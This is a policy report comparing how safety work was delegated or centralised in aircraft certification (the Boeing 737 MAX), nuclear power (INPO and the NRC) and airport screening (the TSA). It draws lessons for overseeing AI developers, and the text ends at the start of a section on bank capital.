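Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo and wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 with an option to buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

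This goal influenced how Boeing described MCAS. At a meeting in June 2013, employees planned to present it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the employees acting for the FAA agreed to the plan.

Others in the same position raised relevant concerns about MCAS. In 2015, one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, colleagues heard another concern, about MCAS working against the pilot and about faulty sensor readings. Boeing's test pilots and other staff discounted this second concern, and the House Transportation Committee concluded that the FAA never heard about it.

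Boeing's procedures made such silence more likely. Members of the unit had to try to settle a problem internally before taking it to the FAA. They could contact the agency directly only about technical questions on an agreed method, and then had to send the unit a summary of the conversation. In a company survey in November 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

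Some of the pressure was inside the FAA. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled agency specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Ending delegation would not have prevented these disputes, because they were about findings by the FAA's own engineers. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 56 percent of certification service staff said the agency was under too much outside influence and that this affected safety.

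Boeing remained legally responsible for its aircraft, regardless of who had checked them. In January 2021 it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines. The government was much better protected, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1984 that crash victims could not sue it over the FAA's system of spot checks on manufacturers' work.

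### What moved back to the FAA

In November 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, the FAA announced that its own inspectors would issue the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. In February 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. It left the rest of Boeing's delegated authority in place.

Congress changed the rules for design approval in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act keeps delegation but gives the FAA more control over it:

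- The FAA must approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit.
- Managers who interfere with the members' work can face civil penalties, and the members may speak to FAA staff directly.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that, like MCAS, move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- Before delegating findings on a critical system, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react.

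The first of these restores part of the pre-2005 arrangement, although the company still employs the members and runs the unit. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made its unit more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against members through their pay or furlough ranking.

Congress soon relaxed one of the act's other requirements. The MAX lacks the modern alerting system that helps pilots on Boeing's other airliners decide which warning to deal with first, because the FAA had accepted that installing one would be impractical and expensive. The act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without such a system after December 2022. By then, Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and Congress exempted them on condition that the company made other safety improvements.

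On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the bolts that held the plug in place and not put them back. The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. Manufacturers normally decide how fast to build, so this was closer to a takeover than anything the agency had done after the crashes. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

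The accident also showed the limits of final certification. FAA inspectors had been signing the certificate for every new MAX since 2019, including this one, but an inspector looking at a finished aircraft can't easily tell whether there are bolts behind a wall panel.

### What Boeing has regained

The FAA had already tried to return authority over the final certificates to Boeing in August 2023. View from the Wing reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the attempt because the FAA had no objective criteria for it. Inspections of the 737 were finding more problems at the time, and the FAA had based its 787 decision on only three inspections. The door-plug accident ended the plan.

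The next attempt was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. It had also renewed the authorisation of Boeing's unit for three years from 1 June 2025.

Since 20 July 2026, the FAA has allowed Boeing to issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. It based this decision on eight months of data in which it saw comparable production quality whether Boeing or the FAA had issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). The FAA still inspects the production line and audits Boeing.

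| Period | Who issued 737 MAX certificates | Who issued 787 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2019 | Boeing | Boeing |
| November 2019 to February 2022 | FAA | Mostly Boeing |
| February 2022 to September 2025 | FAA | FAA |
| 29 September 2025 to 19 July 2026 | Boeing and the FAA in alternating weeks, for some aircraft | Boeing and the FAA in alternating weeks, for some aircraft |
| From 20 July 2026 | Boeing | Boeing |

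Alternating weeks gave the FAA a much better comparison than three inspections did, because the same factories were building the same models throughout. But the FAA's announcement includes no figures, so outsiders can't judge how close the results were. Boeing also knew that the FAA was watching and that its full authority depended on the outcome. Its staff may be less strict once the comparison is over, and the continuing audits would have to detect that.

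### Did delegation cause the failure?

The House Transportation Committee concluded that "excessive" delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight and public safety. Democratic staff wrote its report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report's evidence comes from Boeing's emails and documents, and the technical panel independently reached similar findings about what the FAA had missed. A more serious limitation is that the committee examined only Boeing's unit, so it could not say whether delegation had worked better at other manufacturers.

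The Joint Authorities Technical Review defends delegation in principle. It notes that most aviation authorities delegate, and that extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged and oversees the work properly. The panel's members came largely from such authorities, so they had some reason to defend the practice. But the safety record supports them. The FAA delegated throughout the decade or so before the panel reported, and in that time American airlines lost only one passenger in an accident.

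The history of MCAS also counts against the simplest version of the committee's argument. Boeing's designees had the expertise the FAA was counting on, and at least one of them identified the sensor's weakness three years before the first crash. FAA engineers working alone might never have found it, since they would have depended on the same incomplete documents.

Still, the way the FAA delegated certification was part of the problem, along with weak oversight. The designees' warnings stayed inside Boeing partly because Boeing ran the unit and controlled how its members communicated with the agency. The FAA also gave up its review of the MCAS safety documents, and the panel itself believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Better oversight would have required more experienced engineers, and the FAA had delegated the work partly because it had too few of them.

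The authority to issue certificates for finished aircraft, which Boeing regained in July 2026, has little to do with this problem. An inspector checks that a finished aircraft matches the approved design, and a MAX with the original MCAS would have passed. Preventing another design failure like MCAS depends mainly on the 2020 act and on whether the FAA has enough engineers to use the powers it gained.

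## Nuclear power: an industry inspectorate beside the state regulator

In 1979, American nuclear power companies created a private inspectorate to check one another's plants. The state regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), kept all its powers, unlike the FAA, which gave some of its own work to the manufacturers it regulated. The nuclear companies added private inspection to existing government regulation. The reverse happened in AI testing, where government institutes joined companies that were already testing their own models.

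### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a fault shut down a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, although very little radiation reached the public.

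President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It concluded that the main problems were with people rather than equipment, according to *Physics Today*. The operators' mistakes had turned an incident into a serious accident, but the commission traced them to poor training, unclear procedures and a badly designed control room. It blamed the utility, its suppliers and the NRC for these faults. The training had met the NRC's standards, but the commission called those standards "shallow", according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*.

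The industry had also missed a warning. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. Their reactor was running at low power and they noticed in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* recommended strict government standards. It also recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, because "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety".

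### Why the utilities policed each other

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known account of their reasons, explains that another accident at any plant could turn the public against every plant and bring tougher regulation for all owners, including the careful ones.

When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). The paper also cites research by Rees and Neil Gunningham, who argue that the system keeps working only while the industry fears more regulation.

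The blogger Jack Devanney stresses insurance instead. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners must help pay for damage from an accident at any reactor. But in 1979 the law capped this contribution at $5 million per reactor. An owner stood to lose far more if public anger closed its plant, so reputation was probably the stronger motive.

### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO writes "excellence standards" that go beyond the law and sends teams to check whether plants meet them. The teams include staff from other utilities, who know what a well-run control room looks like. INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, gives its annual budget as about $110 million, most of it from members' dues. INPO has about 375 employees, including specialists on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and expected to borrow another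 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

After an evaluation, INPO gives the plant a written report and an overall numerical score. Both are confidential, but the score still affects the plant's reputation within the industry. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst in a closed session at a yearly conference. Executives whose plants rank near the bottom have to face peers whose businesses could be damaged by another accident.

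If a utility ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive can approach the utility's chief executive and then its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. Suspension is a serious threat because federal rules require owners to carry property insurance of about $1 billion per site, and the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), sells only to INPO members. NEIL also reviews INPO's evaluations, which affect members' premiums.

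INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly because they trust it to keep what they say private. But this confidentiality also prevents people who live near a plant from reading the most searching assessment of it. Tom Walsh, co-chair of the citizens' group Retire Nine Mile One, complained in a letter that an industry group had become the industry's watchdog, "eliminating the public scrutiny of nuclear plants guaranteed by law".

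INPO and the NRC had signed an agreement on sharing operating data by June 1981. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) describes a wider arrangement. NRC inspectors can read INPO's evaluations at the plant. The NRC tries not to duplicate INPO's inspections, and when INPO has found a problem, the NRC steps in to correct it only if the problem is serious and the NRC has no reasonable alternative. The memorandum isn't legally binding, so the NRC can depart from it. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the owner fails to report it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

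The NRC comes closest to delegating work to INPO in training. It accepts INPO's accreditation of a plant's training programme as one way to meet federal requirements, but it still examines reactor operators itself.

### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of whether pressure from other utilities was enough. INPO evaluated the plant in December 1985 and listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving staff performance, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In January, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chairman of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner, that standards there were "unacceptably low". He predicted that staff performance would not improve until the chairman personally acknowledged the problem.

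The NRC was worried too. An NRC document records that in June 1986 the agency fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, which it thought showed complacency, and wrote to the chairman. Neither letter solved the problem.

On 24 March 1987, someone told the NRC that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room. A week later, the NRC ordered the company to shut down one reactor within 36 hours and to keep the other, which was already off for refuelling, shut down (NRC, *Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* adds that the sleeping was a deliberate practice that managers knew about and tolerated.

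In September, the NRC's chairman told the company's executives that the plant would not restart soon (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987). INPO then attacked the managers directly. Pate called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and the company's president resigned on 3 February 1988 (Three Mile Island Alert, 2019). Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO once forced out a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the NRC. He doesn't name the utility, but the description fits Philadelphia Electric.

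The company also paid a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, after its staff decided the management changes had dealt with the root causes.

INPO had identified the decline at Peach Bottom 15 months before the shutdown, but the utility's chairman could ignore its letter while the reactors were earning money. Once they were idle, he needed the NRC's permission to restart them, and INPO's opinion of his managers became much harder to dismiss. A modest government fine had been no more effective than INPO's letter. The crucial evidence that staff were sleeping on duty came from a tip, which suggests that inspections can miss misconduct that staff avoid while inspectors are present.

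### Did the plants become safer?

American plants improved greatly after 1979 by the measures that INPO and the NRC track.

| Measure | 1980 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation (INPO) | About 7 | Fewer than 2 in 1990 |
| Share of its full output that a typical plant was able to produce (INPO) | About 63 percent | Above 93 percent at the end of 2024 |
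| Workers' combined radiation dose per reactor, per year (NRC) | Almost 800 person-rem | About 120 person-rem in 2000 |

The second row measures reliability more than safety. The third starts unusually high because workers spent many extra hours near reactors in 1980 making changes the NRC ordered after the accident. None of the three rows measures the chance of another meltdown, an event too rare to count from year to year.

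The figures also can't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every utility joined and left no outside plants for comparison. The NRC stationed its own inspectors at every plant and required better training, emergency plans and control rooms. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that selling plants into competitive electricity markets, and the mergers that followed, also raised their operating performance by about 10 percent.

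In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled INPO's effect and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). But a model cannot fully replace a comparison group, particularly when two inspectorates expanded at the same time.

Some critics doubted that safety had improved as much as the industry claimed. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by POGO, a group that investigates government failures, accused the NRC of letting serious problems go unfixed for years.

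### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the source of the missed 1977 warning, found a large hole in the reactor's lid. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, and only a lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water.

The acid had been corroding the lid for several years, during which INPO evaluated the plant and the NRC had inspectors there full time. The plant scored well on the NRC's performance indicators. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the lid and drafted an order to shut the reactor for inspection by the end of the year. The company objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to limit the company's financial losses had strongly influenced this decision. In 2006, the company admitted that employees had misled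 the NRC about the lid's condition and agreed to pay $28 million.

Davis-Besse is the best evidence against treating INPO as a simple success. INPO missed the problem there, and the NRC, which could have shut the plant, hesitated. At Peach Bottom, INPO had seen the problem but couldn't shut the plant. The NRC now also uses operating data that INPO collects, which saves work but means that an error in the data could mislead both inspectorates.

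INPO responded to the discovery by trying to judge staff attitudes at plants as well as equipment. In November 2004 it published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which an industry group had drafted with INPO staff. However, attitudes are harder to score than shutdowns, and employees who had misled the NRC might have misled INPO too.

### Changes to the NRC since 2025

In an executive order on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations and reconsider its radiation limits. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that the government is weakening nuclear regulation partly to supply electricity for AI. In October 2025 the NRC also agreed to rely on the Energy Department's testing when it reviews certain new designs. Camacho (2025) reports in *Nuclear regulator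 signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* that former regulators warned this could endanger the public.

By April 2026 the NRC was moving resources from oversight to licensing and planned to inspect plants less often. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justified many of these plans by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

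Nieh may be right about INPO's inspections, but they are a weak reason to cut the NRC's. INPO is voluntary, and its influence at Peach Bottom depended on the NRC. If the NRC does less because INPO does more, INPO partly replaces the government oversight it was meant to supplement, and no law obliges it to fill the gap.

New companies make the problem more urgent. Of the nine companies in an Energy Department programme for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's supplier programme by April. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because Aalo did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. His answer suggests that a weaker or less certain regulator makes the private inspectorate harder to build. TerraPower, which is not among the nine, has since become the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a member, according to ANS's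 *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

It is too soon to say whether the reforms have affected safety. INPO's published figures stop at the end of 2024. They show that sudden shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, so a similar rise in 2026 would not by itself show that the reforms caused harm.

### An INPO for AI developers

Trout argues that frontier developers need something like INPO because a disaster at one company could damage them all. He works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the research. The closest existing body is the Frontier Model Forum, where developers coordinate on managing risks. All the major American developers except xAI belong to it, but according to Lawfare it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Trout thinks the forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

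AI developers share, at least in part, the kind of common reputation that held the utilities together. One developer's trouble quickly affected another when, within two weeks of the export order against Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The leading developers are also few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, and INPO operates with 22 members.

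Competition is a much bigger obstacle. Most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so the owner of a plant in Ohio lost nothing by showing its methods to an inspector from Georgia. INPO has survived the arrival of competition in some electricity markets, but utilities still don't win customers by inventing a better reactor in secret. AI developers do compete on their inventions, and an inspector from a rival might learn how to copy them. A rival could also gain customers from an accident if the public blamed only the company that caused it. Using inspectors who had left the industry would reduce the risk of copying, but their knowledge would soon be out of date.

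AI developers also have no common insurer that can make membership a condition of cover. Trout wants governments to create one by requiring insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a mutual that the developers own. The mutual would have a financial reason to inspect its members. But its premiums would be largely guesswork, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to base them on.

It is harder to say than it was in 2023 whether a regulator could shut down a developer's model. The EU AI Office has this power but has not yet used it. The US government in effect shut down Fable 5, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) claims that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. Shutdowns would be of little use to a private inspectorate if the government kept its reasons secret, because the inspectorate could not tell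 a developer how to avoid one. After the Peach Bottom order, by contrast, the plant's owner knew it had to satisfy the NRC about its managers and operators before it could restart, and INPO could press for the same changes.

The proposals now before the US government resemble the finance industry's system more than INPO. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and the SEC supervises. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). That plan would also put the body under the SEC, according to Fortune (2026). FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, so a body with similar powers would depend less on goodwill than INPO does. But the SEC would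 have to judge whether the body's safety rules were strict enough, and it knows little about AI.

When the oil industry tried to copy INPO, it did not separate the new body from its lobby group. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the co-chairman of a presidential commission suggested a similar body for offshore drilling, alongside strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The commission later urged the industry to keep the body separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil companies, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute. INPO, by contrast, avoids promoting nuclear power so that its members and the NRC can trust its judgement.

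AI developers could copy INPO's system for sharing incident reports without waiting for a regulator or an insurer. INPO collects reports of equipment failures and near misses and sends the lessons to every plant, so that a warning like the one from Davis-Besse reaches other plants before they have an accident like Three Mile Island's. A confidential exchange among AI developers could have passed on the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face attack. Every developer could then have checked its own test environments, and none would have had to reveal how it trains its models. The exchange would not have forced OpenAI's managers to act on their own staff's warning.

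## Airport screening: private work taken over by the state

After airport security failed to stop the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government took passenger screening away from private companies and hired tens of thousands of people to do it. It had responded very differently to the Three Mile Island accident, when it let nuclear companies set up their own inspectorate.

### Airlines, contractors and the FAA

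In 1973, after a wave of hijackings, the FAA began requiring airlines to screen every passenger. Until 2001, it set the standards and the airlines were responsible for meeting them. Some airlines used their own staff, but most hired security companies. By 2000, almost 100 of these companies employed about 18,000 screeners, according to *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

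A new screener needed 12 hours of classroom training and 40 hours on the job. To test screeners, FAA agents posed as passengers and tried to carry guns and other standard test objects through checkpoints. The FAA could fine the airline up to $11,000 for each object its screeners missed. The agents also used fake bombs, which were harder to spot, but the FAA treated those tests as training and issued no fines.

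Screeners missed 13 percent of the standard test objects in 1978 and about 20 percent in 1987. The FAA began keeping the test results secret in 1997, though it admitted to GAO that they were unsatisfactory. In 1999 it ran more of the easy tests and fewer of the hard ones, then combined the scores, so screeners appeared to have improved when they had not.

GAO put most of the blame on staff turnover, which averaged 126 percent a year at 19 large airports. In St Louis it was 416 percent, so the average job there changed hands about every three months. One airport trained 993 screeners in about a year, and 142 of them were still working there at the end. At many of the largest airports, some companies paid new screeners $6 an hour or less, and at one airport a fast-food restaurant paid more.

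The airlines had little reason to pay for better screening. Passengers couldn't tell a good checkpoint from a bad one, and an airline that spent more would still carry connecting passengers screened by a rival that spent less.

GAO also visited Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and Britain, where the government or the airport was responsible for screening. These countries commonly used private companies too, but most paid screeners better and trained them longer, and none reported turnover above about 50 percent. In a joint test, screeners from one of the five countries found objects at more than twice the American rate. GAO could not tell which differences mattered. Still, the visits suggest that the problems in America had more to do with what airlines paid for than with the use of contractors.

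### A federal workforce in one year

All 19 hijackers got through airport checkpoints on 11 September. The 9/11 Commission concluded that they had probably relied on small knives, and the rules at the time allowed blades shorter than four inches. A screener who followed the rules perfectly might therefore have let the hijackers through. The attacks exposed a weakness in the government's standards as well as in the airlines' screening, but Congress focused on who employed the screeners.

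The Senate wanted federal employees to staff airport checkpoints, while the House would have let contractors continue to do so under federal supervisors. The Senate largely prevailed in the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act*, which President Bush signed on 19 November 2001. The act made a new agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), responsible for daily screening and hiring standards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*, federal employees had to take over within a year at all but five commercial airports.

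The federal government took over every part of the function. Federal employees did the screening, the TSA decided how they did it, and the government was accountable for their mistakes. Congress provided the legal power and the money, part of which came from a new fee of $2.50 per flight on passengers' tickets.

The TSA met the deadline, with more than 40,000 passenger screeners in place by November 2002, over twice as many as the private companies had employed. Including the staff who checked hold baggage, it had about 55,000 screeners by early 2003.

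It could hire so quickly because the work did not require rare skills. Applicants needed American citizenship, a high-school diploma or equivalent experience, and a satisfactory score on a federal selection test described in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code. The act raised the minimum training to 40 hours in a classroom and 60 on the job, nearly double the old requirement but still only a few weeks' work. Starting pay was about $23,600 a year, whereas a full-time screener earning $6 an hour would make about $12,500.

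Hiring so quickly was expensive. Federal auditors found that the main recruitment contract, with NCS Pearson, had grown from $104 million to $741 million in less than a year, which works out to more than $12,000 for each screener hired. The TSA also put some screeners to work before finishing their background checks, and by mid-2003 it had dismissed more than 1,000 of them.

### Did federal screeners do better?

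The federal takeover gave screeners better pay and more training, which addressed the causes GAO had identified. By the mid-2000s, turnover had fallen to roughly 20 percent a year. It is much harder to show that screeners found more weapons.

In 2007, *USA Today* obtained the results of tests in which TSA agents hid fake bombs and bomb parts in their bags or under their clothes. Federal screeners missed about 75 percent of them in Los Angeles and about 60 percent in Chicago. Screeners in San Francisco, who worked for a private company, missed about 20 percent. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got banned items past federal screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In a similar round in 2017, screeners reportedly failed about 80 percent of the time.

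Except in San Francisco, these rates are far worse than the 20 percent of 1987, but the tests were also far harder. The later testers hid small parts and knew the procedures they were trying to beat, while the earlier tests used a standard gun that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Nobody has published results from the same test before and after 2001. The absence of another attack like 11 September doesn't show that screening improved, because airlines also strengthened their cockpit doors and passengers became much more likely to fight back.

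Someone outside the TSA was still checking its work in 2015. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, who is independent of the agency, ran that year's tests, and the acting head of the TSA lost his post when the results leaked. But no regulator could still fine whoever ran the checkpoint, as the FAA had fined the airlines.

### Private screeners under federal rules

The five exempted airports, one from each of the TSA's risk categories, kept private screeners as an experiment. In 2004 the TSA turned the experiment into the Screening Partnership Program, which any commercial airport can apply to join. The TSA chooses and pays the contractor, which must follow the same procedures as federal screeners and meet the same hiring and training standards. By law the contractor must also offer at least the same pay and benefits, although House Homeland Security Committee Democrats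 (2026) object that salaries have to match only the TSA's entry level.

The program delegates screening to private companies, but the TSA was reluctant to expand it. In January 2011 its administrator said he would admit no more airports without a "clear and substantial advantage", and the agency turned down most of those that applied. In 2012 Congress required the TSA to accept an airport's application unless private screening would harm security, effectiveness or cost-efficiency.

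GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2012) compared all 16 airports then in the program with the averages for their risk categories and for the country, using data from 2009 to 2011.

| Measure | How it works | Private airports against their category average |
|---|---|---|
| Threat images | The X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon to a real bag, and the screener should spot it | Above average in about half of cases |
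| Yearly recertification | Screeners take tests of X-ray reading, bag searches and pat-downs | Above average in most cases |
| Covert tests | Unfamiliar role players try to bring test items through | Not published |
| Conduct at the checkpoint | Undercover evaluators judge how screeners instruct and treat passengers | Mostly below average, at six airports in 2011 only |

The differences GAO described were slight, and it would not attribute them entirely to the type of employer. Airports also differ in their checkpoint layouts and their passengers. Holidaymakers, for example, bring more forbidden items than business travellers. The detailed results are secret. The airports also chose to join, and the head of Dallas Fort Worth airport told the House Homeland Security Committee in May 2026 that quieter airports had been more likely to do so.

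Earlier studies by the TSA and its consultants had found that private screeners performed as well as federal ones or better. But GAO considered the TSA's own study too weak to base decisions on and asked for statistical tests of the differences, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

Even a perfect comparison of private and federal screeners would mainly show the effect of the employer, because the program changes little else. The 2001 act changed the employer along with screeners' pay, training and supervision. If private and federal screeners perform about equally under the same rules, the employer probably matters less than the rules and the pay, which fits what GAO saw abroad in 2000. Good results in San Francisco today would therefore not show that the system the airlines ran was sound.

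The cost comparison is just as uncertain. The TSA estimated that federal screeners were 17 percent cheaper than private ones in 2007, 3 percent cheaper in 2011 and less than 1 percent cheaper in 2013. GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2015) found that these estimates were unreliable, partly because they left out costs paid by other parts of the government, such as some retirement benefits. At 13 airports, the TSA's figure covered an average of 91 percent of the full federal cost. If the 2013 estimate was low by the same proportion, private screening was about 8 percent cheaper for taxpayers (our calculation).

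Since then, the TSA has rejected any bid above its own estimate of the cost of federal screening. By that estimate, contractors start out no more expensive than federal screeners. GAO noted that a contract's value can rise later and that the TSA did not keep comparing it with the estimate.

### The 2026 proposals

Government shutdowns gave supporters of private screening a new argument. By May 2026, federal screeners had worked through three funding lapses in less than eight months, and shutdowns had affected them on 119 days since the previous autumn, according to the Associated Press' *House committee discusses modernizing the TSA* (2026). Private screeners in San Francisco were paid throughout the 43-day shutdown of 2025 because the government had already funded their contract (Los Angeles Times' *As another shutdown impacts travelers, some see privatizing TSA screening* (2026)).

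The Trump administration's 2027 budget would make the program compulsory for about 250 smaller airports, or 220 by the union's count in PBS News' *What to know about TSA Gold*. The plan includes $477.3 million for contractors and would cut more than 4,500 TSA posts to save $529.3 million, a net saving of $52 million. The White House said airports already in the program had "demonstrated savings" (Government Executive, 2026), but GAO's criticisms make those savings hard to verify.

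Airlines and the screeners' union both opposed compulsory private screening, though the union opposes private screening in general. Congress could deal with the shutdown problem more directly by guaranteeing federal screeners' pay, but by May it had passed none of the bills that would do so.

A second scheme, Gold+, was voluntary and went further. Contractors, or the airports themselves, would have provided the staff and also supplied and maintained the screening equipment. The TSA would have kept its standards and oversight but not set staffing levels, according to Reason's *Airports Are Opting for Private Security Over the TSA* (2026). Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines signed up in July.

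On 24 August, TSA (2026) announced that an "evolved" Screening Partnership Program would replace Gold+, which had not yet started at any airport. Tampa said the same day that it would keep its federal screeners, according to Federal News Network's *TSA to replace ‘Gold+’ in privatization push* (2026). Afar's *TSA’s Plan to Privatize Security Was Quietly Canceled* points out that the agency has not explained why it dropped Gold+ or what "evolved" means. Part of the idea may survive, because in May the TSA allowed contractors in the older program to buy and maintain equipment.

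The compulsory plan was still undecided at the end of September, when Congress extended existing funding to 11 December instead of passing a full budget (eTurboNews' *Government Shutdown*). Twenty of more than 400 airports had private screeners. If Congress approves the plan, the TSA will still write the rules and choose the contractors, so the airlines will not regain the role they had before 2001.

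### Screeners and specialists

The TSA's first year shows that a state can build a very large workforce quickly when it has legal power, money and a deadline. Work that depends on specialised equipment can be harder to speed up. The same act required the TSA to check all hold baggage for explosives by the end of 2002, but only two companies were certified to make the machines this required. Even with funding, they could not make enough in time, and Congress gave some airports another year.

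The experts who test AI models are more like the machines than the screeners, because their supply is hard to increase quickly. A government would need perhaps a few hundred of them, so cost is the smaller obstacle. The TSA's recruitment contract alone cost roughly 50 to 75 times CAISI's budget for 2026 (arithmetic). But nobody can train a capable evaluator in 100 hours, and AI developers compete for the same people. Doubling the pay worked for screeners because they had been earning $6 an hour. A deadline set by Congress might lead some researchers to change employers, but it would not produce many new researchers within a year.

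Governments could leave AI evaluation to contractors under strict public rules, as the Screening Partnership Program does with airport screening, but they would still face the shortage of expertise. A TSA tester with a fake gun knows at once whether the screener missed it, but a government official needs much of a private evaluator's expertise to tell whether the evaluator missed a dangerous ability in an AI model.

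## Bank capital: letting banks measure their own risk

Bank supervisors have long had to check specialists who know more than they do. A large bank knows its borrowers far better than an official who reads its files, so from 1996 regulators let banks calculate some of the figures that determine how much capital they must hold. Researchers later found that banks short of capital tended to report less risk, and regulators have since moved to limit banks' use of their own calculations.

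### What capital is for

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders. A bank that lends 100 might raise 92 from depositors and other creditors and 8 from shareholders. If the loans lose 5, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If the loans lose 10, the shareholders lose all 8 and the bank is 2 short of what it owes everyone else, so a government that insures deposits may have to pay.

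Shareholders often prefer to put in less capital because the same profit then gives them a higher return. A profit of 1 is a return of 12.5 percent on capital of 8, but about 31 percent on capital of 3.2. Regulators therefore set a minimum, and they tie it to risk because a bank that lends to start-ups needs more protection than one that holds government bonds. They multiply the value of each asset by a risk weight, add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets, and require capital equal to a percentage of that total. Whoever chooses the weights therefore has a large influence on how much capital the bank needs.

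### From fixed weights to banks' own models

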